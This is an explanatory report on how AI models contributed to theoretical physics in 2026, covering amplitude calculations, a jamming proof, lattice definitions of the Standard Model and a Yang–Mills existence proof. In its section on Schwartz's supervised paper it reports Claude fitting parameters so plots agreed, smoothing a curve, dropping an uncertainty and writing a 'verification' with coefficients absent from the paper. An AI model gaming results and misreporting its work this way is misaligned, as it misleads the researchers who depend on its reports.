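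Each route cost between $1,000 and $2,000. According to von Hippel's *It Got to My Field* (2026), at least 90% of the computing cost was for the language model, so a physicist who had written the code herself could have run the calculation for at most about $200 per route. The challenge relied on a shortage of computing power that turned out not to exist. Claude followed what von Hippel calls a clear recipe, which physicists had refined over several papers. Another group reached most of the same result at about the same time with much less help from AI.

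So the result is weak evidence about whether AI can get around a real computing limit, which von Hippel had wanted to know. It is much better evidence that a model can carry out a long and difficult procedure from the literature without supervision. He doubts that a model could have done so six months earlier.

Physicists gained another term in a series that they use to look for patterns and test other methods. The editors of 张's newspaper comment that AI didn't discover new physics here. (The old record was three years old, not 12 as they write. It took 12 years to get from three loops to eight.) Dixon said that most theorists he knew had long accepted that language models would change physics one day, and that for him that day was 1 September.

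### Formulas and proofs

Physicists already knew the method for the nine-loop calculation but not the answer. In three other projects, they had a good idea of the answer but lacked a general formula or direct proof.

The earliest, from February, also concerns amplitudes. A gluon's helicity, plus or minus, describes how it spins relative to its motion. Physicists had long assumed that tree amplitudes are zero if one gluon has minus helicity and all the others have plus. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) explains the usual reason. The calculation ends by multiplying an expression by the last gluon's squared momentum, which is zero for a massless particle. But this argument fails if the expression is infinite. *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026), which OpenAI wrote with physicists from four universities and institutes,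 shows that the amplitude is nonzero in "half-collinear" arrangements. No collider can produce these arrangements with more than three gluons, because they require complex momenta or a spacetime with two time dimensions.

Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) describes how the physicists and the AI divided the work. The physicists chose the problem and the half-collinear case, following an observation in earlier work by Edward Witten and others. They calculated the amplitudes for small numbers of gluons by hand and got expressions whose complexity grew faster than exponentially. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified these, found a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons. A version of GPT-5.2 with additional software then independently derived the same formula and proved it in about 12 hours. The formula also passed two standard tests by satisfying a relation that builds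 each amplitude from smaller ones and a theorem about gluons with almost no energy.

Anthropic competes with OpenAI and might be expected to play down the model's part, but it credits GPT-5.2 with a formula the physicists hadn't found. It also points out that knowing where to look was the physicists' contribution. A follow-up paper, *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026), shows how far such expressions can shrink. For five gravitons, the hypothetical carriers of gravity, the full expression has 44 terms. In one region of momenta, it reduces to

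([21] + [31] + [41]) × ([32] + [42]) × [43]

where [21] is a number calculated from the momenta of particles 2 and 1, and likewise for the others. Simplification of this kind suits language models well. Zihan Zhou told the 2026 amplitudes conference about another example, a general formula in the theory of water waves that he and a colleague had found with Claude's help, as von Hippel reports.

Giorgio Parisi, who shared the 2021 Nobel Prize in Physics, and Francesco Zamponi had been missing a proof since 2014. If you squeeze loose spheres together, at some density they lock into a rigid heap, which physicists call jamming. With three colleagues, Parisi and Zamponi had worked out a theory of jamming in a space with infinitely many dimensions, where the mathematics is simpler. It contains three exponents that describe how quantities change close to the transition:

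a = 0.29213…, b = 0.70787…, c = 0.41574…

The numbers a and b add up to 1 to every precision the group could calculate. If the sum is exactly 1, then two measurable exponents are related by α = 1/(2 + θ), where θ describes how rare very weak forces between touching spheres are and α describes how many spheres almost touch. Matthieu Wyart and collaborators had derived this relation from a different idea, that a jammed heap is only just mechanically stable. A proof that a + b = 1 would show that the two theories' notions of "only just stable" are equivalent, at least in infinitely many dimensions.

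Parisi and Zamponi (2026), in *A proof of an identity for the critical exponents of jamming*, describe a conversation with Claude of 40 prompts. They first had the model study the equations numerically and write a program to test the conjecture more precisely. Only at the end did they ask for a proof, which they say Opus 4.7 "essentially derived" by itself. Its main idea fits on one line. The theory contains a function f and a positive weight p. Multiplying the equation for p by f(1 − f) and integrating gives

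c(D − 2N) = (1 − a − b)K

where K is the integral of p f(1 − f), N is the integral of p f²(1 − f), and D is the integral of p times the squared slope of f. The physicists already knew from the stability of the heap that D = 2N, so the left side is zero. Then either K is zero or a + b = 1. K is positive if f lies between 0 and 1. Numerical solutions had always shown this, but proving it was the one tricky point. The proof uses a type of equation that also describes how an advantageous gene spreads through a population, and whose solutions stay between 0 and 1 if they start there.

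Parisi and Zamponi checked the argument and found inconsistencies in an early version, which the model then corrected. They also cut some obscure passages from its write-up. They have published their conversations with the model, so readers can check how much they steered it. The proof assumes some properties of the theory's solution that are well supported numerically but that nobody has proved rigorously. Unlike the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, it's short enough for a specialist to read.

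The model's part is much less clear in Chen and Yin (2026), in *Exact All-Level Positivity of the Bosonic Veneziano Amplitude*. Gabriele Veneziano's formula of 1968 helped lead physicists to string theory. It implies an endless series of ever heavier particles, and for each mass and spin it yields a coefficient that acts like a probability, so it can't be negative. For the lightest massive particle without spin, in a spacetime of D dimensions, the coefficient is

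(26 − D) / (8(D − 1))

This coefficient is negative if D is more than 26. Physicists have known since the 1970s, from a theorem about the states of a string, that no other coefficient is negative when D is 26. But nobody had shown this for every coefficient directly from the formula, and the best general proof worked only up to D = 10.

Chen and Yin close the gap by calculating each coefficient from earlier ones, using a rule whose contributions are all plainly positive except in the last six steps. Those six steps reduce to a polynomial with 1,360 terms, and a computer-algebra program confirmed with exact arithmetic that every term has a positive coefficient. Chen and Yin caution that this doesn't yet explain physically why the last steps work out. They describe AI's role only in the acknowledgements, as "assistance from GPT-5.6 Sol". That could mean anything from finding the key idea to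 tidying up the code, so the paper is weak evidence about what a model can do.

### Faster programs for colliders

AI can also improve the programs that physicists calculate with. In July, *Scattering Amplitudes as Programs* (2026) presented a "self-evolving" search for programs that calculate amplitudes for particle collisions. In November, Wehlen (2026) reported in *AI agents act as search tool for more efficient collider physics calculations* that algorithms proposed by language models can make these calculations more efficient.

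In a typical program search, people choose the task and write an automatic test. A language model proposes changes to a working program, the test rejects versions that give wrong numbers and times the rest, and the fastest become the starting point for the next round. The test is fairly strict because it checks results against the original program's, but a new program could still fail at energies or angles the test doesn't cover. A faster program can be valuable because experimenters compare their data with enormous numbers of simulated collisions, but it doesn't add to what physicists know about nature.

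### A supervised paper and its errors

Matthew Schwartz's project shows what can go wrong without a strict check. Around the turn of the year, he set out to have Claude Opus 4.5 do all the work on a problem at the level of a second-year graduate student, which he was confident he could solve himself. He limited himself to text prompts and never edited a file.

The problem concerns the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of particles produced when an electron and a positron collide. With three outgoing particles, the C-parameter can't exceed 0.75, but with more it can. Around 0.75, the usual approximation fails because each further term contains logarithms that become too large. Physicists correct this by adding up the most important parts of infinitely many terms, which requires a "factorization" formula that splits the calculation into manageable pieces.

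Schwartz first gave the whole task to the leading models in one prompt, and all of them failed. He then had three models draw up a plan with 102 small tasks, which Claude worked through one by one. It produced a 20-page draft in three days. The draft looked professional, but when Schwartz read it closely, he found one error after another. His account for Anthropic includes these:

| What Claude produced | What was wrong |
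|---|---|
| Plots in which theory and simulation agreed | Claude had adjusted parameters to make them match |
| A smooth curve with an uncertainty band | It had left out one source of uncertainty as too large, and altered the curve to look smoother |
| The central factorization formula | It had copied the formula from a different physical system without adapting it |
| A statement that faint radiation changes C in proportion to its energy | The change depends on the square of the momentum out of the plane |
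| A document "verifying" the formulas | It contained coefficients that weren't in the paper |

The wrong factorization formula was the most serious error, because all the later results depended on it. Schwartz didn't notice the error at first and then needed hours to be sure the formula was wrong. After he told Claude which part was wrong, it derived a new formula and redid the calculations. He also had GPT and Gemini check the work. They caught many of Claude's errors, but in a few places all three models missed the same terms, which shows that agreement between models can't rule out shared errors.

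The finished paper, *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (2026), took two weeks, 110 drafts and 36 million tokens. Schwartz estimates that it would normally have taken a year. In the paper, he credits Claude with all the calculations and himself with directing the project and validating the results. The paper contains a new factorization theorem and a prediction that experiments can test, which a follow-up project is comparing with data. Of the results described here, this one is the closest to an experimental test and needed the most correction.

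Later models needed far less help with the jamming proof and the nine-loop calculation, which suggests rapid progress within nine months, but those problems were also easier to check. Parisi and Zamponi knew which equation the proof had to end with, and the nine-loop result had to satisfy many conditions. Schwartz's model could produce a convincing curve without getting the physics right, and a better model might do the same on a problem that is equally hard to check.

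Emre Onur Kahya reported that Claude rebuilt the core of his thesis in 10 hours. As the thesis's author, he was well placed to judge the result. But the thesis had already shown that its question has an answer. If the thesis or papers based on it were in Claude's training data, Claude may also have reproduced parts of it from that data.

### Which results go beyond the 50 problems

The research projects compare with TheoPhysEval as follows:

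| Project | Did anyone know the answer? | Was there a known method? |
|---|---|---|
| TheoPhysEval | Yes, the contributor | Yes |
| Kahya's thesis | Yes | Yes |
| Schwartz's paper | No | Mostly, but it needed a new factorization formula |
| Nine loops | No | Yes |
| Collider programs | Yes, from existing programs | For the calculation, but not for speeding it up |
| Veneziano amplitude | Yes, from another theorem | Only up to 10 dimensions |
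| Gluon formula | Only for small numbers of gluons | No |
| Jamming identity | Yes, numerically | No |

The jamming proof and the gluon formula go furthest beyond the test problems. In both, the model supplied a step that capable specialists had looked for or could have used, and that no paper explained how to take. The inventors of the jamming theory had lacked a proof of the identity for 12 years. The model's step was to multiply by f(1 − f), which looks simple in hindsight. Chen and Yin's proof may belong with these two if the model contributed its main idea.

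The nine-loop calculation was longer and more independent than the work in the test, but not more original. TheoPhysEval stopped most attempts after eight hours, whereas Claude worked for days towards an answer that nobody knew. Schwartz's paper also goes beyond the test as a piece of physics, but it is weaker evidence of what an agent can do alone, because the model failed without him. Kahya's thesis doesn't go beyond the test.

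These projects can't show how often such attempts succeed, because physicists and companies rarely publish the conversations that produced no result. TheoPhysEval, by contrast, counted every failure. An AI company was directly involved in the work on the gluon formula and the nine-loop calculation, and Schwartz published his account on Anthropic's website.

People chose the question in all of these projects. In *Claude-shaped science*, Schwartz (2026) describes later leaving more of this choice to Claude by letting it look for problems that suited it. This led to BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations. Claude found uses for these calculations in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. At first, many of the connections were correct but of little scientific interest, so Schwartz brought in specialists from those fields to steer the work towards questions they cared about.

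## AI and the open questions of fundamental theory

AI models' calculations on amplitudes, jamming and collider physics start from theories that physicists take as given. In autumn 2026, models also helped with the question of whether such theories are properly defined. The Standard Model describes all known elementary particles and every force except gravity. Experiments have confirmed it for about half a century, but Craig (2026), in *A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions*, writes that in one sense physicists don't know what the theory is.

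Physicists have a recipe for approximations, a series of tree and loop diagrams that works well only if a force is weak. Inside a proton, the strong force is too strong for this. Most of the proton's mass comes from the motion and interactions of its quarks and gluons, and adding more loops doesn't bring a calculation of that mass closer to the right value. A complete definition of the theory has to determine its predictions in such cases too.

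In 1974 Kenneth Wilson found a way to do this for the strong force by replacing continuous space and time with a grid of points, or lattice. On a finite grid the theory has a finite number of variables, so every prediction is an enormous but well-defined integral that a computer can estimate. Physicists have calculated the proton's mass this way. For more than 50 years they have been unable to extend the method to the whole Standard Model because of the weak force.

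### Left-handed particles on a grid

Physicists call an electron left-handed or right-handed depending on which way it spins relative to its motion. The force behind radioactive beta decay acts only on left-handed electrons, but putting the theory on a grid disrupts this asymmetry.

The equation for a particle contains the slope of a wave. On a grid with spacing a, the slope becomes a difference between neighbouring points:

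slope at x ≈ [f(x + a) − f(x − a)] / 2a

For a wave with the same value everywhere, this gives zero, as it should. But it also gives zero for the fastest-changing wave the grid can hold, which alternates between +1 and −1 from one point to the next, because f then has the same value at x + a and x − a. The grid replaces the momentum p with sin(pa)/a, which is zero at p = 0 and again at p = π/a.

The extra zero corresponds to an extra particle. The sine rises through zero at p = 0 and falls through zero at p = π/a, so the two particles move in opposite directions, which in one dimension means they have opposite handedness. In the four dimensions of space and time, there are 2⁴ = 16 particles instead of one, eight of each handedness. A theory written for left-handed particles therefore also contains right-handed copies subject to the same force. Holger Nielsen and Masao Ninomiya proved that,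 under modest assumptions, no formula for the slope avoids this problem.

Wilson dealt with the unwanted copies by adding the term [1 − cos(pa)]/a to the equation. The term is zero at p = 0 but 2/a at p = π/a, so the copies get heavier as the grid gets finer and eventually stop mattering. This is good enough for the strong force, which acts equally on left-handed and right-handed particles. But because the term acts like a mass, it mixes the two kinds, which the weak force treats differently.

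In the 1990s Rajamani Narayanan and Herbert Neuberger found a version, called overlap fermions, that removes the copies and keeps an exact distinction between left and right. (Fermions are the class of particles that includes electrons and quarks.) The drawback is that whether a wave counts as left-handed now depends on the force field.

Quantum theory adds up contributions from all possible force fields. Each contribution is a complex number, which one can picture as an arrow with a length and a direction, or phase. The overlap method fixes the lengths but leaves the choice of directions open. That choice affects the predictions, because two arrows of equal length can add up to anything from zero to twice that length, depending on their directions.

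The phase must vary smoothly with the field and respond almost entirely to changes nearby. It must also respect gauge invariance, so that two descriptions of the same physical field give the same physics. Finally, if the field changes step by step and returns to where it started, the phase must return too. Following a correct rule at every step doesn't guarantee this, just as a traveller who resets her watch in every time zone can come home from a trip around the world with the wrong date.

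Martin Lüscher met all these conditions for forces of the same mathematical type as electromagnetism. His method gradually shrinks the field to zero while keeping track of the phase. It fails for the weak and strong forces because the strength of their fields is a sum of two parts that shrink at different rates. Suppose the parts are 10 and −10, which cancel. Halving the underlying potential halves one part but quarters the other, which leaves 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. The field has become stronger, but the overlap method is reliable only if the field stays weak around every small square of the grid. Several physicists solved special cases, but the general problem stayed open for more than 25 years.

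### Finer grids instead of weaker fields

Nathaniel Craig heads particle theory at the University of California's Santa Barbara campus and also holds a visiting post at OpenAI. According to Newsroom America's *Physicist Proposes Candidate Lattice Definition of the Standard Model* (2026), he had worked out a strategy but lacked a proof that covered every necessary case, and Astra led the work on the detailed proof. This account comes from Craig's guest post for OpenAI, *A step toward defining the Standard Model on a lattice*, and the company has an interest in how people see Astra's part. However, the post credits Craig with the original idea, which is not the most flattering version for Astra.

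The construction refines the grid without changing the strength of the field. Craig uses the field on the original grid to reconstruct a smooth field that also fills the gaps between the points. He then takes its values on grids with a third of the original spacing, a ninth, and so on. On each grid, one can follow the field around a closed loop and find the angle by which the phase has changed on returning to the start.

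Suppose this mismatch is 50 degrees on the original grid, 20 on the next, 5 on the one after, and tends to zero. The differences between successive grids are then 30 degrees, 15 degrees and so on, and they add up to 50 degrees, exactly the correction that the original grid needs. Each difference also has a formula for how the phase responds to a small change in the field at a given place, and the sum of these formulas is the rule that Lüscher's conditions require.

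The argument works only if the sum converges and the mismatch really does disappear on the finest grids. Convergence is in doubt because each refinement multiplies the number of points by 3⁴ = 81, so the contribution of a single point has to shrink even faster. It does, thanks to a balance among the particles' charges. If antiparticles count too, one family of matter particles in the Standard Model has 15 left-handed members. Physicists assign each a "hypercharge", which belongs to the force that combines with part of the weak force to give electromagnetism. In units of one sixth, six members have hypercharge 1, three have −4, three have 2, two have −3 and one has 6. The cubes add up to zero:

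6 × 1³ + 3 × (−4)³ + 3 × 2³ + 2 × (−3)³ + 6³ = 6 − 192 + 24 − 54 + 216 = 0

Physicists have long known that the Standard Model would be inconsistent without such cancellations. Craig's proof removes the largest terms from each comparison between grids by using a more general cancellation, which covers the strong, weak and hypercharge forces together. It then shows that the mismatch disappears by comparing the field with an auxiliary one in which the charged particles form pairs whose phases cancel.

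The paper is well over 100 pages long with its appendices, and it comes with a Lean version of the main proof. Long chains of estimates like these are tedious and easy to get wrong, so they suit a model that can work for hours and a computer that can check every step.

### Witten's shorter route, and why the result is a candidate

Edward Witten of the Institute for Advanced Study, one of the most influential living theorists, took up the subject within weeks. In *A Note On Lattice Definition of Gauge Theories With Chiral Fermions*, Witten (2026) credits Craig with using several new ideas to overcome the difficulties in enough generality to include the Standard Model.

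Witten also describes a different way to get there. He puts only the force field on the grid, fills in the gaps as Craig does, and lets the particles live in continuous space. No unwanted copies appear, because the slope of a wave in continuous space needs no approximation. The phase comes from a formula that physicists already had:

contribution of the particles = |D| × exp(−iπη)

Here |D| is the length of the arrow. To find η, the eta invariant, one extends the field into a fifth dimension and solves an equation there. The field can be extended in many ways, but all give the same phase if the particles' charges balance. This method works for any type of force and in any number of dimensions, whereas Craig's proof needs extra conditions on the particles.

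Craig's claim is safer now that Witten, a leading expert, has reached the same goal by a partly independent route. Hsu had proposed the same variant in a paper that appeared while Witten was writing his own. But Witten's shorter route also makes the original proof look less essential. Witten relies mostly on established facts, lists several similar earlier proposals, and suggests that his main novelty may be a more precise treatment of the phase. Most of the ingredients were therefore already in the literature. Craig and Astra added a complete argument, which got other physicists to look at the problem again.

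Craig calls the result a "candidate" definition. His construction gives definite predictions for any one grid, but space and time have no grid as far as anyone knows. A full definition requires that the predictions approach a limit as the spacing goes to zero, and that the limit is the Standard Model that experiments have tested. For the strong force, there is a good argument that allowing only weak fields around each small square makes no difference in that limit. The strong force gets weaker at short distances, so on a fine grid nearly all the fields that matter satisfy the restriction anyway. The argument doesn't cover the force associated with hypercharge, because that force gets stronger at short distances.

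Physicists also can't use the definition to calculate much yet. To calculate the proton's mass, a computer picks force fields at random, with probabilities given by the lengths of their arrows, which all point the same way. Witten notes that this "Monte Carlo" method fails in practice when the arrows point in different directions, because most of them cancel. If the arrows' average is a thousandth of their typical length, the computer needs about a million samples just to reduce the random error to the size of the average. On a grid twice the size, the average would typically fall to a millionth, and the computer would need a trillion samples.

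In the terms used for the starlight example, this is a calculated result, though an unusually fundamental one. It gives a theory that physicists already accept a firmer basis, but does not predict a new particle or force.

### Existence without a mass gap

Yang–Mills theory raises the question of what happens when the grid is removed. In 1954 Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down a type of theory that turned out to describe every force except gravity. Electromagnetism is the simplest case, and the two nuclear forces are more complicated. Von Hippel's blog post *Yang-Mills Exists* (4gravitons, 2026) explains that physicists' well-tested approximations and simulations did not satisfy mathematicians, because nobody had written down axioms for the exact theory and proved that something satisfies them.

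Simulations on finer and finer grids give numbers that seem to converge, but that doesn't prove they do. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … can also seem to converge, since it reaches about 14.4 after a million terms and the next million add only 0.7, yet it grows beyond any limit.

*Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, by Jaffe and Witten, is the official description of a problem that the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving. A solver has to prove that the theory exists and has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass greater than zero.

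A quantum theory can exist without a gap. Electromagnetism without matter is a well-understood example. Its particle, the photon, has no mass, and a photon's energy falls as its wavelength grows, with no minimum. The gluons in the equations of the strong force have no mass either, but in simulations they always bind together into particles that do, the lightest of which weighs a little less than two protons. A proof of the gap would explain from first principles why this happens and why the strong force has such a short range.

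OpenAI's model proved that Yang–Mills theory exists but did not prove the mass gap, so the million-dollar prize remains unclaimed. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced the result on 26 October, alongside results on waves and on the difficulty of certain computing problems. The Yang–Mills result also covers quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the theory of quarks and gluons. According to 张 (2026), in *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现*, the model wrote its Yang–Mills proof on 9 September, the day after OpenAI presented the Navier–Stokes proof, and its QCD proof nine days later. Formal verification was complete on 16 October.

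Together with Craig's work, these results change which theories have a definition:

| Theory | On a grid | Without a grid |
|---|---|---|
| Yang–Mills theory without matter | Since the 1970s | OpenAI's model proved existence, and outside physicists have checked the theorem |
| QCD | Since the 1970s | OpenAI has a proof, but the physicists have not yet assessed it |
| The Standard Model | Craig's candidate | OpenAI has a proof for a larger, unified theory that contains it, also not yet assessed |

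If the assessment of the unified theory is favorable, that proof would go further than Craig's construction in one respect, because it needs no grid. But it would concern a larger theory, which no experiment has shown to describe nature.

### What the committee found

OpenAI published its other two results of 26 October almost at once, but it held back its Yang–Mills proof on the advice of a group of experts. David Gross, who shared the 2004 Nobel Prize in Physics for discovering that the strong force weakens at short distances, organised the group at OpenAI's request. He recruited Arthur Jaffe, co-author of the official problem description and a pioneer of such existence proofs, along with Michael Douglas, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov.

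Von Hippel thinks the company clearly wanted the approval of a leading figure in the profession. Gross and Craig also belong to the same institute in Santa Barbara, which gives the group a loose tie to OpenAI. The group's findings don't suggest that it was lenient, though.

Many mathematicians objected to an announcement without a proof. Lausson (2026), in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*, reported on 5 November that the committee hoped to release the Lean version the following week, but that the 1,147 written pages would take longer. By then Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, had explained that they were checking whether the Lean definitions and problem statement matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

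In their statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues report that the theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to show that the constructed theory is Yang–Mills theory. The logic was sound, but a theorem that a theory with certain properties exists is only as informative as the list of properties. Proving that a number's square is 4, for example, doesn't show that the number is −2, since 2 passes the same test. In physics, a theory in which particles never interact satisfies many of the general axioms, so showing that a theory satisfies only those axioms would prove very little. The committee devised stricter tests, and OpenAI's construction passed them.

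A computer checking the proof could not have found this weakness, because the proof contained no errors. Finding it required people who knew what Yang–Mills theory is supposed to be. Of AI's results in physics so far, this is the clearest case of a formal proof that needed a physicist's judgement to determine what it had proved.

The committee also found that OpenAI's material didn't properly credit the earlier work on which the construction rests. Without knowing that work, outsiders can't judge how much the model added. If much of the construction was already in the literature, the model's achievement was to complete a programme that mathematical physicists had begun.

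By then the dispute over secrecy had changed the committee's policy. Its members still think a short, fixed delay is useful, so that a proof can appear with an account of what it establishes. But they now believe the physics community should set such a rule, and until it does, they will not delay releases. On 25 November they published all the remaining material, including the work on QCD, marking it as unassessed and noting the problems they already knew of.

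### How much the existence proof matters

The press made the result sound closer to the prize than it is. In *Нейросеть OpenAI поставила физиков в тупик*, Antipov (2026) used a headline about a machine approaching the solution of a million-dollar problem and wrote that nobody could fully make sense of the proof. Proving that the theory exists is part of the prize problem, but there is no reason to think it is most of the work. The methods that establish a theory's existence may reveal nothing about its lightest particle.

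A more serious objection is that physicists hardly needed the proof. Von Hippel writes on 4gravitons that the problem had great prestige but few people worked on it, because it seemed too difficult and not especially urgent. Physicists designing experiments at the LHC didn't need to know whether Yang–Mills theory exists, because the calculations already agreed with measurements. Von Hippel does think a rigorous proof could help convince sceptics when the usual shortcuts are themselves in dispute.

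His explanation for why AI solved it now is partly economic, since trying the problem no longer means risking a career. Ethan Sussman and Levent Alpöge, who later announced the Riemann proof, had also been working on Yang–Mills theory with language models. According to OpenAI's timeline, the company had its result before they posted their unfinished work.

OpenAI partly answers the charge of exaggeration in its announcement, which calls the results "discoveries" but also describes the manuscripts as raw research data that experts must still turn into scientific understanding. That is a fair description of more than a thousand pages that few people have read. A stronger defence is that proving a mass gap requires a theory to prove it about, and now there is one. The existence proof will look much more important than it does today if someone uses this construction to prove the gap, but physicists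 may rarely need it again if the gap requires a completely different construction.

Like Craig's, this is a calculated result. The theory dates from 1954, and the proof establishes something about it without changing what it predicts.

### Black holes and quantum gravity

Anthropic's November results concern gravity, for which physicists have no accepted quantum theory. Claude settled how strict a limit on the mass of the lightest black hole can be, and showed that a universe full of hot gas changes suddenly into one with a black hole.

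Both results were calculated in simplified universes, which theorists study to learn about quantum gravity in general. For example, the sudden change had been derived from gravity and now also follows from a quantum theory without gravity, so two descriptions that are supposed to be equivalent agree on one more point. The calculation was a test of the mathematics, though not of nature, since theorists would have had to give up a widely used idea if the two descriptions had disagreed.

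Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist who has worked with Witten on the entropy of expanding universes, later wrote a preprint on quantum gravity using about 400 million tokens of Astra. That is more than 500 times what the agent used on an average TheoPhysEval problem, which suggests a long collaboration rather than a single successful prompt.

Physicists usually test a theory of quantum gravity by checking whether it reproduces known results about black holes. The best known is Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking's formula, in which a black hole's entropy is a quarter of the area of its horizon, in suitable units. A theory that contradicts the formula is probably wrong. But string theory and its rival, loop quantum gravity, both reproduce it from very different assumptions, so agreement with the formula does little to show which theory is right. A new theory that passes this test is still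 only a proposal, and measurements that could test it further are very hard to make.

### Has AI made a breakthrough in theoretical physics?

TheoPhysEval stated in October that autonomous agents had not yet achieved a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. OpenAI's model had already written its Yang–Mills proof by then, but the company announced it about two weeks after the paper appeared, so the paper couldn't have taken it into account. Whether the statement still holds depends on how "autonomous" and "theoretical physics" are defined.

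Craig's construction doesn't contradict it. Witten's reaction suggests the result is notable, but Craig chose the problem and had the strategy, and the agent supplied a proof he hadn't been able to complete. Physicists also knew where to look for the gluon formula, but Craig's problem was older and much better known.

The Yang–Mills proof is the best counterexample. Experts had considered the problem too hard to build a career on, and the proof has passed tests that its makers didn't design. OpenAI's model may also have found it autonomously, but the company has published little about the process beyond a rough timeline, so outsiders can't tell how much its staff steered the search or how many attempts failed.

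Physicists can also reasonably disagree about which subject a proof that Yang–Mills theory exists belongs to. It is about as large a result as any in the field for a mathematical physicist, who works to make theories rigorous, but it changes nothing for someone who wants to know what dark matter is. The organisers' own test falls somewhere between these views, since most of its problems require calculating numbers that follow from a known theory, and neither Craig's result nor OpenAI's changes any of those numbers.

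By the end of November, the October statement was out of date for the mathematical foundations of physics but probably still right for new physical ideas. No agent working alone had produced a new principle or mechanism that physicists widely considered worth testing. AI's successes on old theories are only indirect evidence about when an agent might do so. Yang–Mills theory and the Standard Model had precisely stated gaps for AI to fill, but a proposal for new physics usually begins when someone notices a gap that nobody has stated yet.

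## Choosing the question and the approximation

Taste, as physicists use the word, means noticing a gap that nobody has stated and finding a version of the question that someone can calculate and that is still worth answering. If taste is the hard part of theoretical physics, as many theorists say, an AI system could solve 49 of 50 problems and still be far from discovering anything.

Physicists haven't always acted as if they believed this. Chandra and colleagues point out that Olympiads, graduate admissions and doctoral qualifying exams have long selected physicists for their ability to solve set problems, and that one tradition among theorists is to "shut up and calculate". A sceptic might think theorists started to prize taste only when machines learned to calculate, so the claim that taste matters needs evidence.

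### What physicists have noticed

Chandra and colleagues report that when they asked agents for new problems, the agents focused too much on details that a person might find uninteresting. They also found agents poor at changing direction. When a problem turns out to be too hard, agents seldom look for a simpler one that is just as interesting, as a good researcher would.

In the starlight example, someone could ask how much the Sun's slight bulge changes the bending. That question has a definite answer, but the effect is less than a millionth of an arcsecond and wouldn't help anyone choose between Newton and Einstein.

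Chandra and colleagues say that they can't quantify these observations, that other researchers may have had different experiences, and that they make no claim about future AI. They also don't compare AI with people, and new graduate students propose many dull problems too.

Schwartz saw Claude find connections that were correct but uninteresting, and other physicists have noticed similar problems. Sous writes that in a research project models still drift, forget what they have already established and often struggle to find the next meaningful step. He and his co-authors also tried agents on several open problems in theoretical physics, using the kind of software that had worked on mathematical conjectures. According to Ansari and colleagues, the agents made much less progress than in mathematics and didn't fully solve a single problem. The paper doesn't list the problems, and an agent can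 fail at an open problem for many reasons besides poor taste. Still, three separate groups describe much the same weakness, so it is probably real, though nobody knows how large it is.

### A guessed wavefunction

Sous illustrates taste with two famous pieces of theory. One is Robert Laughlin's explanation of the fractional quantum Hall effect. By 1982, experimenters had confined electrons to a thin layer, cooled it almost to absolute zero and applied a strong magnetic field. Physicists expected the ratio of the sideways voltage to the current to settle at certain values when the electrons completely filled the lowest set of quantum states. It also settled at a value that corresponds to that set being one third full. This would not happen if the electrons did not affect each other, so the explanation had to involve their repulsion.

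The direct approach is hopeless. There are about 10⁸¹ ways to distribute 100 electrons over the roughly 300 states that they would fill to one third, and a full calculation has to weigh all of them. In 1983 Laughlin guessed the answer instead. He wrote down a wavefunction, the formula whose squared size gives the probability of finding the electrons in given places:

ψ = [product of (zᵢ − zⱼ)³ over all pairs of electrons] × exp(−Σ|zᵢ|²/4)

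Each z is a complex number that marks one electron's position in the layer, in suitable units. In a strong field, the lowest-energy states are powers of z times a bell-shaped factor, which explains the general form. Quantum theory requires ψ to change sign when two electrons swap places, so the power must be odd. A power of 3 also keeps the electrons well apart. Halving the distance between two electrons cuts the probability by a factor of 2⁶ = 64, compared with 4 for a power of 1.

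The remaining step is to count the states. With N electrons, each z appears to a power of at most 3(N − 1), so the electrons share 3(N − 1) + 1 states. For example, 100 electrons share 298 states and fill about a third of them, as in the experiment. Laughlin's judgement was in choosing to guess, and in betting that the crystal, its impurities and even the exact law of repulsion didn't matter to the main result. He shared the Nobel Prize in 1998.

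### Magnets in 3.99 dimensions

The other example, by Kenneth Wilson and Michael Fisher, concerns phase transitions. A magnet loses its magnetism above a critical temperature. Near that temperature, patches form in which the atoms' magnetic directions agree, and the patches grow without limit as the temperature approaches the critical value:

patch size ∝ 1/|T − T_c|^ν

To find the exponent ν, physicists used the Ising model, which reduces a magnet to a grid of arrows that point up or down and tend to point the same way as their neighbours. This already leaves out nearly everything about a real magnet, yet ν has the same value for a fluid at the point where liquid and vapour become indistinguishable.

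The crudest theory assumes each arrow responds only to the average of the others, and gives ν = 0.5. This is wrong in three dimensions because fluctuations around the average affect one another. In four dimensions this influence fades at large scales, and 0.5 is correct. Wilson and Fisher therefore treated the number of dimensions as adjustable in their 1972 paper, *Critical Exponents in 3.99 Dimensions*, and solved the problem in 4 − ε dimensions, where ε is small.

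The calculation follows what happens as one zooms out from the grid. Let u be the strength with which fluctuations affect one another, and t the distance from the critical temperature. In suitable units, and keeping only the largest terms, they change at these rates:

u changes at the rate εu − 3u²

t changes at the rate (2 − u)t

At the critical temperature the magnet looks the same at every scale, so u must stop changing, which happens at u = ε/3. Then t grows at the rate 2 − ε/3. The exponent is one divided by this number:

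ν = 1/(2 − ε/3) ≈ 1/2 + ε/12

The approximation is reliable when ε is small, because u is then small too and the omitted terms hardly matter. Wilson and Fisher then set ε = 1 to return to three dimensions. The table compares the results and how much the patches grow when the temperature gets 100 times closer to the critical value.

| Calculation | ν in three dimensions | Growth of the patches |
|---|---|---|
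| Crudest theory | 0.5 | 10 times |
| 1/2 + ε/12 | 0.583 | 15 times |
| With the next term, 7ε²/162 | 0.627 | 18 times |
| Precise modern calculation | 0.630 | 18 times |

One term of the series closes almost two thirds of the gap between the crudest theory and the precise value. The third term makes the result worse, at about 0.608, because the series doesn't converge. Physicists therefore also need judgement about how to use the series.

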